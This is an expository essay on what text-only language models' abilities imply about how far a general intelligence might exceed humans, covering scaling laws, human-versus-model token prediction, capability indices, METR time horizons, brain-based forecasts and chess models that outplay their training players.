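# What the abilities of text-only language models tell us about how far a general intelligence could exceed humans

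## The inference and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections, that takes in text and predicts how it will continue. The first ones to attract wide attention learned from writing alone, without images, sound or a body, and were trained only to predict the next piece of text. Even experienced forecasters underestimated how quickly such models would improve. In summer 2021, a competition offered them cash, expert advice and plenty of evidence, and asked them to predict how well the best models would do on two tests in each of the next four years. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) reports that one year later the models had already gone well past the consensus forecast for 2024.

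Some people infer from this record that a general intelligence (a system at about human level or above across most intellectual tasks) with senses, more computing power and better training would far exceed humans, since a network achieved so much without them. Others reply that a system trained on human writing will stay close to the level of the people who wrote it. Both claims are about what a particular kind of training can produce, so it helps to know what that training involves.

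### How a text-only language model learns

Training starts with an enormous collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code. Software splits this text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. An unusual name, for example, may be split into two or three tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token on a fixed list comes next, and these probabilities add up to one.

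The training procedure then compares the prediction with the token that actually came next. For each connection in the network, it calculates whether strengthening or weakening the connection slightly would have made that token more probable, and it adjusts the connection's strength, called a weight, a little in that direction. It repeats this with more text. To write, a trained model picks a token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and predicts again.

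Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion words, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025). A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12.

Training reduces the prediction loss, which is the model's average surprise at the next token. Surprise at a single token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared. Surprise is zero when the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The example below uses invented probabilities for the last three words of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", a sentence adapted from Oh and Linzen, and counts each word as one token.

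| Next token | Model A: probability | Model A: surprise | Model B: probability | Model B: surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| city | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Tupelo | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.38 | | 1.07 |

The two models differ only in that B has learned a fact about Elvis, which cuts the loss by more than half. Over a real body of text the effect would be tiny, because most tokens are more like "of" than like "Tupelo". A small drop in average loss can therefore reflect a lot of new knowledge. The loss also can't fall to zero, because no amount of learning would let a model be certain which noun comes after "I purchased a".

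The model stores the fact about Elvis because storing it lowers the loss, even though nothing in the objective is specific to Elvis or geography. It learns grammar, arithmetic, and what a character in a story would plausibly do next for the same reason. This is the usual explanation of why training on such a narrow task produces such wide abilities. In the version given in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025), language already packages the concepts and causal patterns that people think with, so a strong enough learner exposed to it "learns a compressed model of the world".

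### Base models and later training

A network that has had only this training is called a base model, and it is awkward to use. Bowman points out that a base model tends to continue an instruction instead of following it. Users have to write the start of a document that would naturally continue with what they want, such as "The translation of 'cat' in French is", or supply examples. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) gave a base version of Llama 3 the line "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" and it answered 12. It had picked up from the two examples that every sum should be one too high.

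Developers give the systems people use today further training, using demonstrations by people and then reinforcement learning, which strengthens or weakens behaviours according to a reward. At first the reward came mostly from human judgements of the answers. More recently developers have added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where the model earns a reward when an automatic check accepts its answer. Many current systems also run code, search the web, take in images and write out long reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, found that earlier improvements had come largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in the initial training, while recent ones had come increasingly from training after the base stage and from extra computing power during use. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind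 study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that scaling up pure text prediction would not be enough even for human-level general intelligence.

"Text-only" can mean that a model's inputs and outputs are all text, that it learned only from human writing, or that its training rewarded only imitation. An extrapolation has to be clear about which meaning it relies on. All three are true of a base model. For a 2026 system that writes mathematical proofs, the first may be true while the others are not, since much of its skill may come from trial and error against a checker rather than imitation. Its successes are weak evidence about what text prediction does alone, but much better evidence about what improved training adds.

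Without this distinction, enthusiasts can credit text with abilities that came from reinforcement learning, and sceptics can hold the failings of base models against later systems that have gone beyond them. Bonial and colleagues avoid the second mistake. They argue that language models extrapolate from their training data and fall short of advanced reasoning, but they explicitly exclude agents and models with tools from this claim.

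### The inference in five steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Models given only text, a simple objective and no body acquired broad abilities.
2. Those inputs fall short of what a general intelligence could have.
3. Ability rises as the inputs improve.
4. Nothing stops the rise near the human level.
5. So a general intelligence would far exceed humans.

Step 1 is the best supported. Bowman's survey describes models that learned a board game only from written lists of moves, yet formed an internal record of where the pieces stood. The main objection is that current abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them "jagged" because the same systems excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks.

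Step 2 correctly describes text-only models, which have never seen a cup fall, but the argument also needs the missing inputs to be holding the models back. One objection is that human writing may already carry most of what people have learned by looking at things and handling them, so eyes and a body would add little. The usual defence of step 1 strengthens this objection, because the better language is as a compressed model of the world, the less a camera would add. Someone defending the inference can still point to computing power and training methods, which are also inputs and which more text would not supply.

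For step 3, Bowman compares three models from OpenAI. The original GPT could do simple text labelling but could not generally write coherently. GPT-2 could write reasonably well, and GPT-3 was useful across a wide range of language tasks. Their designs hardly differ, but training GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much computing power as training the original GPT. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give prediction loss from model size, data and computing power, quantify the trend. The lack of new concepts counts against step 3, because more and better input may only improve how a model recombines ideas that people already had. Genewein and colleagues discuss this hypothesis as the abstraction barrier.

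Step 4 is the hardest to support, because it says that something is absent. Language models have plainly surpassed people at one task, predicting the next word, which is what they are trained to do. Oh and Linzen compared many models' word-by-word predictions with how long readers spent on each word. As models got better at predicting, their predictions at first matched the reading times more closely. Past a certain point the match got worse, because some words were predictable to the models but not to the readers. Oh and Linzen attribute this to the models' memory, both of the training data and of earlier words in the same text. Training on human text therefore does not limit a model to human performance at predicting it, though a better memory for facts and phrases falls short of better thinking.

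*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* argues that such an AI could do so in principle. Its example is a model that has to predict an astronomer's notebook and does best by working out how the planets move, even if the astronomer never did. Silver and Sutton (2025) make the human-ceiling objection in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, writing that imitating people "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". They still expect superhuman systems to come from learning by experience, which is a different route to step 5.

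The objection to step 5 itself is limited headroom, where headroom is how much better than the best human it is possible to be at a task. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect relatively few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where machines far outperform people.

Even if every objection failed, steps 1 to 4 would support only "exceed", not "far exceed". A curve that keeps climbing but flattens as it goes will cross the human level and may then stay just above it for a very long time. Genewein and colleagues describe the range of possibilities. If each equal gain in ability requires multiplying effective compute (computing power times gains in the efficiency of algorithms), progress is slow. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, and effective compute keeps growing exponentially, ability also grows exponentially. They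 think nobody can say for certain which will happen.

### Faster, more numerous, or better

"Exceed" is ambiguous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, somewhat as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The guide compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

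Extra speed and extra people can help with the same task by different amounts. The guide estimates that one person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one. It gives no such estimate for quality, because it is unclear what multiplying the quality of someone's thinking by ten would mean.

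*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post, quotes Bostrom's illustration of what speed alone could do. A mind running a million times faster than ours would get through a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. That is roughly right, since eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years. The reading-group guide gives electronic components a ten-million-fold speed advantage over neurons, but a model may need a vast number of component operations for each step of thought, so its overall advantage could be much smaller.

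The distinction matters because speed and copying barely depend on the inference from text-only models. Once a program can do a piece of intellectual work at human level, its owners can run it on faster hardware and make as many copies as they can pay for. This would be true even if the human ceiling were real and every copy thought exactly like a competent person. Genewein and colleagues write that the abstraction barrier might cap any single system at about human level, but that a large enough group of such systems could still go far beyond it. Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could eventually bring about the others, because a fast enough mind would have time to design a better one.

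The argument from text needs all its steps to support the claim about quality, which is that a future system would think in ways no human can manage. Clock speeds don't support this claim, and it is the one that the human ceiling and the abstraction barrier threaten most directly.

### When an extrapolation deserves trust

Extrapolation means fitting a pattern to known cases and using it to predict a case beyond them. People routinely do this successfully with tides and the wear on bridges. They tend to succeed when their measure means the same thing across the whole range, when they know why the pattern holds, and when someone has already used it to correctly predict a case well outside the data.

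The evidence on whether a stable measure exists is mixed. Prediction loss on a fixed body of unseen text is about as stable as any measure in this field, but few people care about it for its own sake, and the measures they do care about become less useful over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models largely drafted under human direction, found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score near the top and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores. An exam that humans set and mark may show that a system has reached the level of the best candidates, but it then provides little information about how far above them the system is.

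Researchers only partly understand the mechanism behind these abilities. They know that loss falls because training is designed to lower it, and they can see why stored facts and a grasp of how the world works would help. They know much less about what happens inside a model when it solves a problem. Bowman wrote in early 2023 that no technique could satisfactorily lay out what knowledge or reasoning a model was using. Without such a technique, it is hard to say whether whatever produces human-level competence would keep increasing it beyond that level.

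The test outside the fitted range has one well-known success. Before OpenAI finished GPT-4, its staff fitted a curve to the losses of small models that together used about a thousandth of the final model's resources. They extended the curve, and GPT-4's loss matched the prediction. But the prediction covered only loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Bowman reports that across 202 language tasks, performance sometimes improved smoothly with scale, sometimes jumped, and sometimes stayed flat or got worse. A forecaster could therefore have used the curve to predict the next model's loss and still have had little idea what the model would be able to do.

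## GPT-3 and the forecasts made from its error curve

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, nearly all of them connection weights. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens of text, without training it for any particular task.

GPT-3 could still do many tasks. If a user put a few examples of a task in the input, the model would often do the task, which researchers call few-shot learning. Bowman reports that OpenAI seems to have discovered how well this worked only after training the model. Users took several more months to find that GPT-3 did better on hard problems when they asked it to write out its reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time, while the next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got about half right.

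The loss was much less surprising. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, for which they trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. With enough data, the loss followed L = (K/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and K is a constant. Multiplying N by ten therefore cuts the loss by about 16%, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a hundred million. The loss followed similar curves for data and computing power, and the network's exact shape hardly affected it. GPT-3 extended the range of computing power about a hundredfold, and its loss stayed close to the curve.

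In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen argued that the last small drops in a language model's loss require the most intelligence. A model learning to predict text first learns common letters, words and grammar, and its loss drops quickly. After that it can improve only by getting rarer and harder things right, such as whether a character already knows a secret, or what follows from an argument. Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and asked on what grounds anyone could say that a model that matched it lacked understanding.

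The simplest extrapolation extends the line to the human level and then past it. The forecaster has to know how the line continues and where humans fall on it.

### Where the line goes

Kaplan's team advised spending most of any extra computing power on bigger networks. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that this was wrong, and that size and data should grow together. To demonstrate it they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. They also fitted a new formula:

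L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. The exponents α and β set how quickly each penalty shrinks. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give these results:

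| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3's size) | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The computing power needed for training grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so each of the last two steps takes about a hundred times more. Each step halves the part of the loss that training can still remove, from 0.25 to 0.12 to 0.06. The last row would also require a large share of the public text people have ever written.

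Small differences in loss can go with large differences in skill, which matters because those numbers seem to leave little room for the loss to fall further. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about as much computing power as Chinchilla, but had more parameters and was trained on less data. Its loss was only 0.06 higher, according to the formula. Yet Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla over 67% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

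In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recovered much of DeepMind's data from a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their constants barely change the predictions for existing models, putting Chinchilla's loss at 1.97 instead of 1.94, but they matter more for forecasts of larger ones. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.814 for the model ten times larger. The new value for E is 1.82, so according to the refit no model of any size could get that low.

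### Where people are on it

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated around 1950 that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of surprise per character for a human guesser. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser just as unsure. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, a 2022 blog post, converts Shannon's range into a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token, which is far too wide a range to tell which model first overtook people.

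A 2020 presentation gave more precise figures, a perplexity of 12 for humans and 20.5 for GPT-3, which would have left GPT-3 well behind. But the human figure used to judge the extrapolation of GPT-3's error curve was itself a bad extrapolation. Researchers had asked people to rate how natural sentences looked, fitted a curve to the ratings of some weak models, and extended the curve a long way to reach "human".

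*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), which grew out of the blog post, tested people on the same task as the models. In the first of two experiments, 60 participants worked through random passages of web text, guessing each next token and then seeing the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right, while GPT-3 got 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took around five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

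Accuracy counts only the top guess, but models learn to assign a probability to every possible token. People can't write down 50,000 probabilities, so the second experiment inferred them indirectly. Players saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by the smallest version of GPT-2, and chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given token was the real one. An answer of 80% means that the player considers one token four times as likely as the other. If only three tokens are plausible and the right one is four times as likely as each of the others, its probability is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds. From 1,640 such comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that human perplexity was higher than that of the language models they tested. According to the earlier post, even a toy two-layer network did better than the players.

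The perplexity result is the less reliable of the two. It covers only 120 passages, it depends on the assumption that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, and people who are bad at putting numbers on their confidence score worse. Some players also found the scoring confusing. In the accuracy game, people had to guess tokens that are fragments of words. When the researchers kept only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably, though the models stayed ahead. A commenter on the original post objected that people who call a Go program superhuman are comparing it with champions who have trained for years, while nobody has spent years training to guess tokens.

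Even if the models beat people fairly at next-token prediction, that is weak evidence about their thinking, because GPT-2 also won and it wrote worse prose than the people it beat. A writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, while a predictor needs accurate odds for all of them, including whether a particular website uses "however" more often than "but". Much of the models' advantage may also come from memory. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that models can store more general knowledge than people, and that a model can predict well and still plan badly.

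This is a problem for the simple version of the extrapolation. If reaching the human level of loss meant having human-level intelligence, small models would have had it by 2019. Branwen's argument could still hold with a stricter estimate of the human level, but someone would then have to explain why that estimate is the one that matters. The games do support what Oh and Linzen's reading times suggested, that models can predict text better than the people whose writing they learned from.

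### From loss to skills

Forecasting skills from loss requires knowing how the two are related. Lukas Finnveden examined this in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), using OpenAI's tests of eight sizes of GPT-3 on dozens of tasks. He rescaled the results so that zero meant guessing and 100% meant a perfect score, grouped the tasks, and plotted performance against loss. The points lay close to smooth trends, which he extended to estimate how much computing power each score would take.

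Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least a thousandfold increase in training computation, and more likely a hundred-thousandfold or millionfold increase if developers just scaled up the same recipe. In early 2023, GPT-4 scored 95% on one of the tests, HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most sensible ending to a short description. People score about the same. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training computation, but outside estimates put it at less than a hundred times GPT-3's. Finnveden had expected better methods to reduce the computation needed, and they seem to have done so faster than he expected.

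Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised the 2021 forecasting competition described earlier. One of its tests was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics contests, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the middle of 2022 and 52% by 2025. The 2022 result was 50.3%, so models had nearly reached in one year the score that forecasters expected to take four.

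The model was Minerva, a large language model that Google had trained further on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics. Minerva wrote out its working, tried each problem many times and gave the answer it reached most often. With only one attempt per problem, it scored 33.6%. The further training, written working and repeated attempts don't involve moving along GPT-3's loss curve, so a forecaster who knew the curve exactly would still have missed most of the jump. Bowman reports that by early 2023 GPT-4 had passed the 2025 forecast for the competition's other language test.

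Both exercises also end where a test saturates, because extending a trend in scores can help predict when models will reach the top of the test but not how good they will be afterwards.

### Joining tests into one scale

One way past this is to link easy tests to hard ones. Anson Ho and colleagues did it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using a method similar to the one that lets exam boards compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model m has an ability C and each test b has a difficulty D, and the expected score is

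score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Take a test with s = 0.1. A model 20 points above its difficulty should score 88%, and one 40 points above should score 98%. The test can hardly tell those two apart, but a harder one can, and models that have taken both tests fix the distance between them. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores.

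Epoch AI publishes a running version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It defines Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, as 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, as 150. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On mathematics tests alone GPT-6 Astra reaches 170, a record, but on software engineering it gets 164 against Fable 5.1's 167. By November 2026 two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had moved to the top, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

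The scale has no ceiling, so it can be extended indefinitely, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units in the way that a thermometer does. One more degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, while one more point on a test could be a trivial improvement or a huge one. This problem applies to the index too, because its units depend on the S-shaped formula that Ho and colleagues chose. Someone could stretch the top half of the scale, change the formula to match, and fit the same scores equally well. The models would stay in the same order, but the change could affect whether progress looked steady, slowing or explosive.

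### Hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models in a unit that is easy to understand, the time that tasks take people. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Models usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

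GPT-3's time horizon was about nine seconds. Later estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and, for Claude Opus 4.6, from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
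| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in late 2025, another year of growth would give about 19, 37 or 93 hours, depending on which rate continues.

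Forecasters have guessed both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments for expecting an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 fell well short. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, with 40 hours near the top of her range. Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks, and by March she thought 100 hours was more likely.

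By then the measurements were becoming less reliable. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it rated at eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November METR published results from a new set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. A work week is close to the 37 hours that the middle trend gives, near the top of Cotra's January range, and well below her March guess. The trend has passed this check, but the check is loose because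 most of the human times in the new set are again estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate of the horizons is therefore better known than their length, at least for tasks like METR's.

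Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty climbs steadily. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. So Lewis's complaint about unequal units applies even to a scale marked in hours.

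Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and METR found that models did worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap doesn't make METR's measurements wrong, but it does mean that a "one-week" model can't yet take over an employee's week of work.

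### Comparisons with the brain

Another approach is to compare language models with the brain by number of connections instead of comparing test scores. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, pointed out in 2023 that a human brain has around 100 trillion connections and a large language model has a trillion at most. Yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He suggested that the networks might have a better learning algorithm than the brain.

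Language models certainly store facts efficiently, but a model parameter is not equivalent to a synapse, and the brain uses many of its connections for seeing and moving. The larger difficulty is how much text the models need. By the age of 12, a child has met 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. With only a child's amount of text, the data penalty alone in the Chinchilla formula is 2.2, so even an infinitely large network would have a loss of about 3.9, or a perplexity near 50 instead of Chinchilla's 7. The exact figure means little, because this is far less data than DeepMind used for the fit, and the calculation ignores the gains from training on the same text repeatedly. Still, it is clear enough that children learn to talk and reason from an amount of text that would leave a standard language model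 close to useless.

The brain has many more connections than the models do, but it learns from far fewer words. A system that learned as much from each page as a person does, and read everything, would know and understand far more than anyone alive. Children already learn that efficiently and language models already read very widely, but nobody has shown that one system can do both. We can't work out from scaling laws whether one could, because they describe the inefficient kind of learning.

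Cotra made the most careful attempt to turn brain comparisons into dates. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, she estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One anchor was the computation a brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 operations a second for about a billion seconds, that comes to 10^24 operations. Another was all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41 operations. She weighted these and several anchors in between, and arrived at a median date of around 2050 for such an AI. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

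Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, a third of the childhood figure, and outside estimates put GPT-4 well above that figure. Neither model immediately brought about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. This didn't refute Cotra, who had given the childhood anchor only 5% of the weight. But her anchors were 17 orders of magnitude apart, and most of her forecast came from her judgment of how to weight them. The amount of computation the brain does turned out to be a poor guide to when models would match its abilities, and it is a worse guide to what a model could do with twice as much.

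### Past the last human score

None of these curves visibly changes at the human level. Loss kept falling after models became better than people at guessing tokens, and METR's trend shows no sign of slowing as tasks become longer than a working day. This modestly supports the claim that nothing stops progress near the human level, which is the hardest step in the argument to defend.

It is harder to say how far a model exceeds humans, because each scale becomes difficult to interpret for a different reason. A lower loss eventually reflects a better grasp of quirks in web text as much as anything people would call intelligence. The Epoch index uses two AI models to set its scale, and scores can keep rising for as long as people can write harder questions and check the answers. A score of 200 would mean that a model beats today's models on such questions, not that it is twice as clever as something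 that scores 100.

METR's unit has an even firmer limit because it is the time a person takes to do a task. A task that no person could complete has no length in human hours, and those are the tasks that would require a qualitatively better mind. Cotra doubts that the unit is meaningful even up to that limit. One-hour jobs such as finding a bug are hard to split up, but a month of software work usually divides into pieces that different people can do. If that holds generally, copies of a model that can reliably finish two-week tasks, working in teams with good records, could handle projects of almost any size, even though an ordinary engineer could do every step. They would be faster and more numerous than people, but not better. Cotra suspects that this won't fully work, because splitting a project up well is itself hard and people do better when they understand the whole. Her best candidate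 for a task that really does take a year is a mathematician's struggle with a difficult conjecture.

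## Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

A chess rating depends only on results against other players, so it can still measure the skill of a player who is better than any human. Researchers can also choose exactly which games a model learns from, so they can test the supposed human ceiling on models that learn from people.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate weak players and then measured how well the networks played. They define transcendence as a model outperforming every person or system it learned to imitate.

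### The experiment

The games came from Lichess, a free chess website where people played about a billion games between January and October 2023. Zhang and colleagues made three training sets by leaving out players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained separate networks on each. The networks were transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, with 50 million parameters each. GPT-3 has 3,500 times as many.

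Each game was a line of characters that began, for instance, "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the network learned to predict the next character. It never saw a board, a list of rules or player ratings, and it got no reward for winning. During a match, the researchers fed in the moves so far and the network wrote the next one. If it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

To rate the networks, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, at three of its weaker settings. The network trained on players rated up to 1000 reached between 1450 and 1500, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 450-point advantage takes about 93% of the points available in their games. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players.

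In both successful cases, the networks outplayed the players they learned from only when a setting called temperature was low. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable option. At temperature 1, the model picks each option with the probability it assigned to it. At lower temperatures it picks the likelier options more often, and near zero it almost always picks the top one.

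### Why copying alone isn't enough

Suppose a model perfectly imitates three players who find the best move in some position 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. If each player supplied the same number of games, the model finds the move 40% of the time, which is better than the weakest player but worse than the strongest.

The same is true over any set of positions, because the model's expected score is the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best player's score. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any number of players, provided that each is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position.

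Lowering the temperature gets around the theorem. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In a position where 40% of players find the good move and 10% choose each of six bad moves, a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities, giving 0.16 for the good move and 0.01 for each bad move. The total is 0.22, so the good move's share is about 73%. This share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The process works like a vote that the good move wins without a majority, because the other players split their votes among the bad moves.

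Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampling at a low enough temperature outperforms every player it learned from if, and only if, it would also do so by always choosing the most probable move. They describe two situations where this must happen. In one, the model learns from a single player who knows the right move but sometimes moves at random, so it can surpass that player by leaving out the random moves. In the other, each player is perfect in some kinds of position and plays at random in the rest.

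To see where the improvement came from, the researchers analysed 100 games that the 1000 network played against Stockfish's weakest setting. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The average chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per move, but in some positions it rose by more than five. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing sensibly for a while and then giving away a queen. Different players blunder at different moments, so a vote removes most of the blunders.

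Low temperatures also helped several language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. That suggests the mechanism works outside chess, but it doesn't show that those models surpassed the people who wrote their training text.

### When the players share a mistake

The statistician Francis Galton found a similar effect at a fair in 1906, where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The blog post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* uses this example to argue that a language model is limited by the wisdom of the crowd, which can be well above that of anyone in it. A commenter objected that this works only if human errors are mostly random, and that they may instead be mostly shared biases.

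The table shows how much it matters whether players make the same mistakes. In both cases 40% of players find the good move, but the other 60% are spread over six bad moves in one case and all fall for the same trap in the other.

| Temperature | Chance of the good move if mistakes scatter | Chance of the good move if everyone makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
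| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

When the most common move in a position is a mistake, lowering the temperature toward zero makes the model almost certain to play it. Lowering the temperature also can't help the model find a strong move that no player would make, because a move with zero probability stays at zero.

A real network does more than count votes, because most positions after roughly the fifteenth move never occurred in the training games. The network has to predict what players would probably do from similar positions, so even finding the majority's choice in this experiment required some generalisation.

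The researchers also attribute the 1500 network's failure to shared mistakes. They measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety in the 1500 set than in the other two. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that 1500-rated players are weaker than 2000-rated players because they all lack the same knowledge, not because they make random slips.

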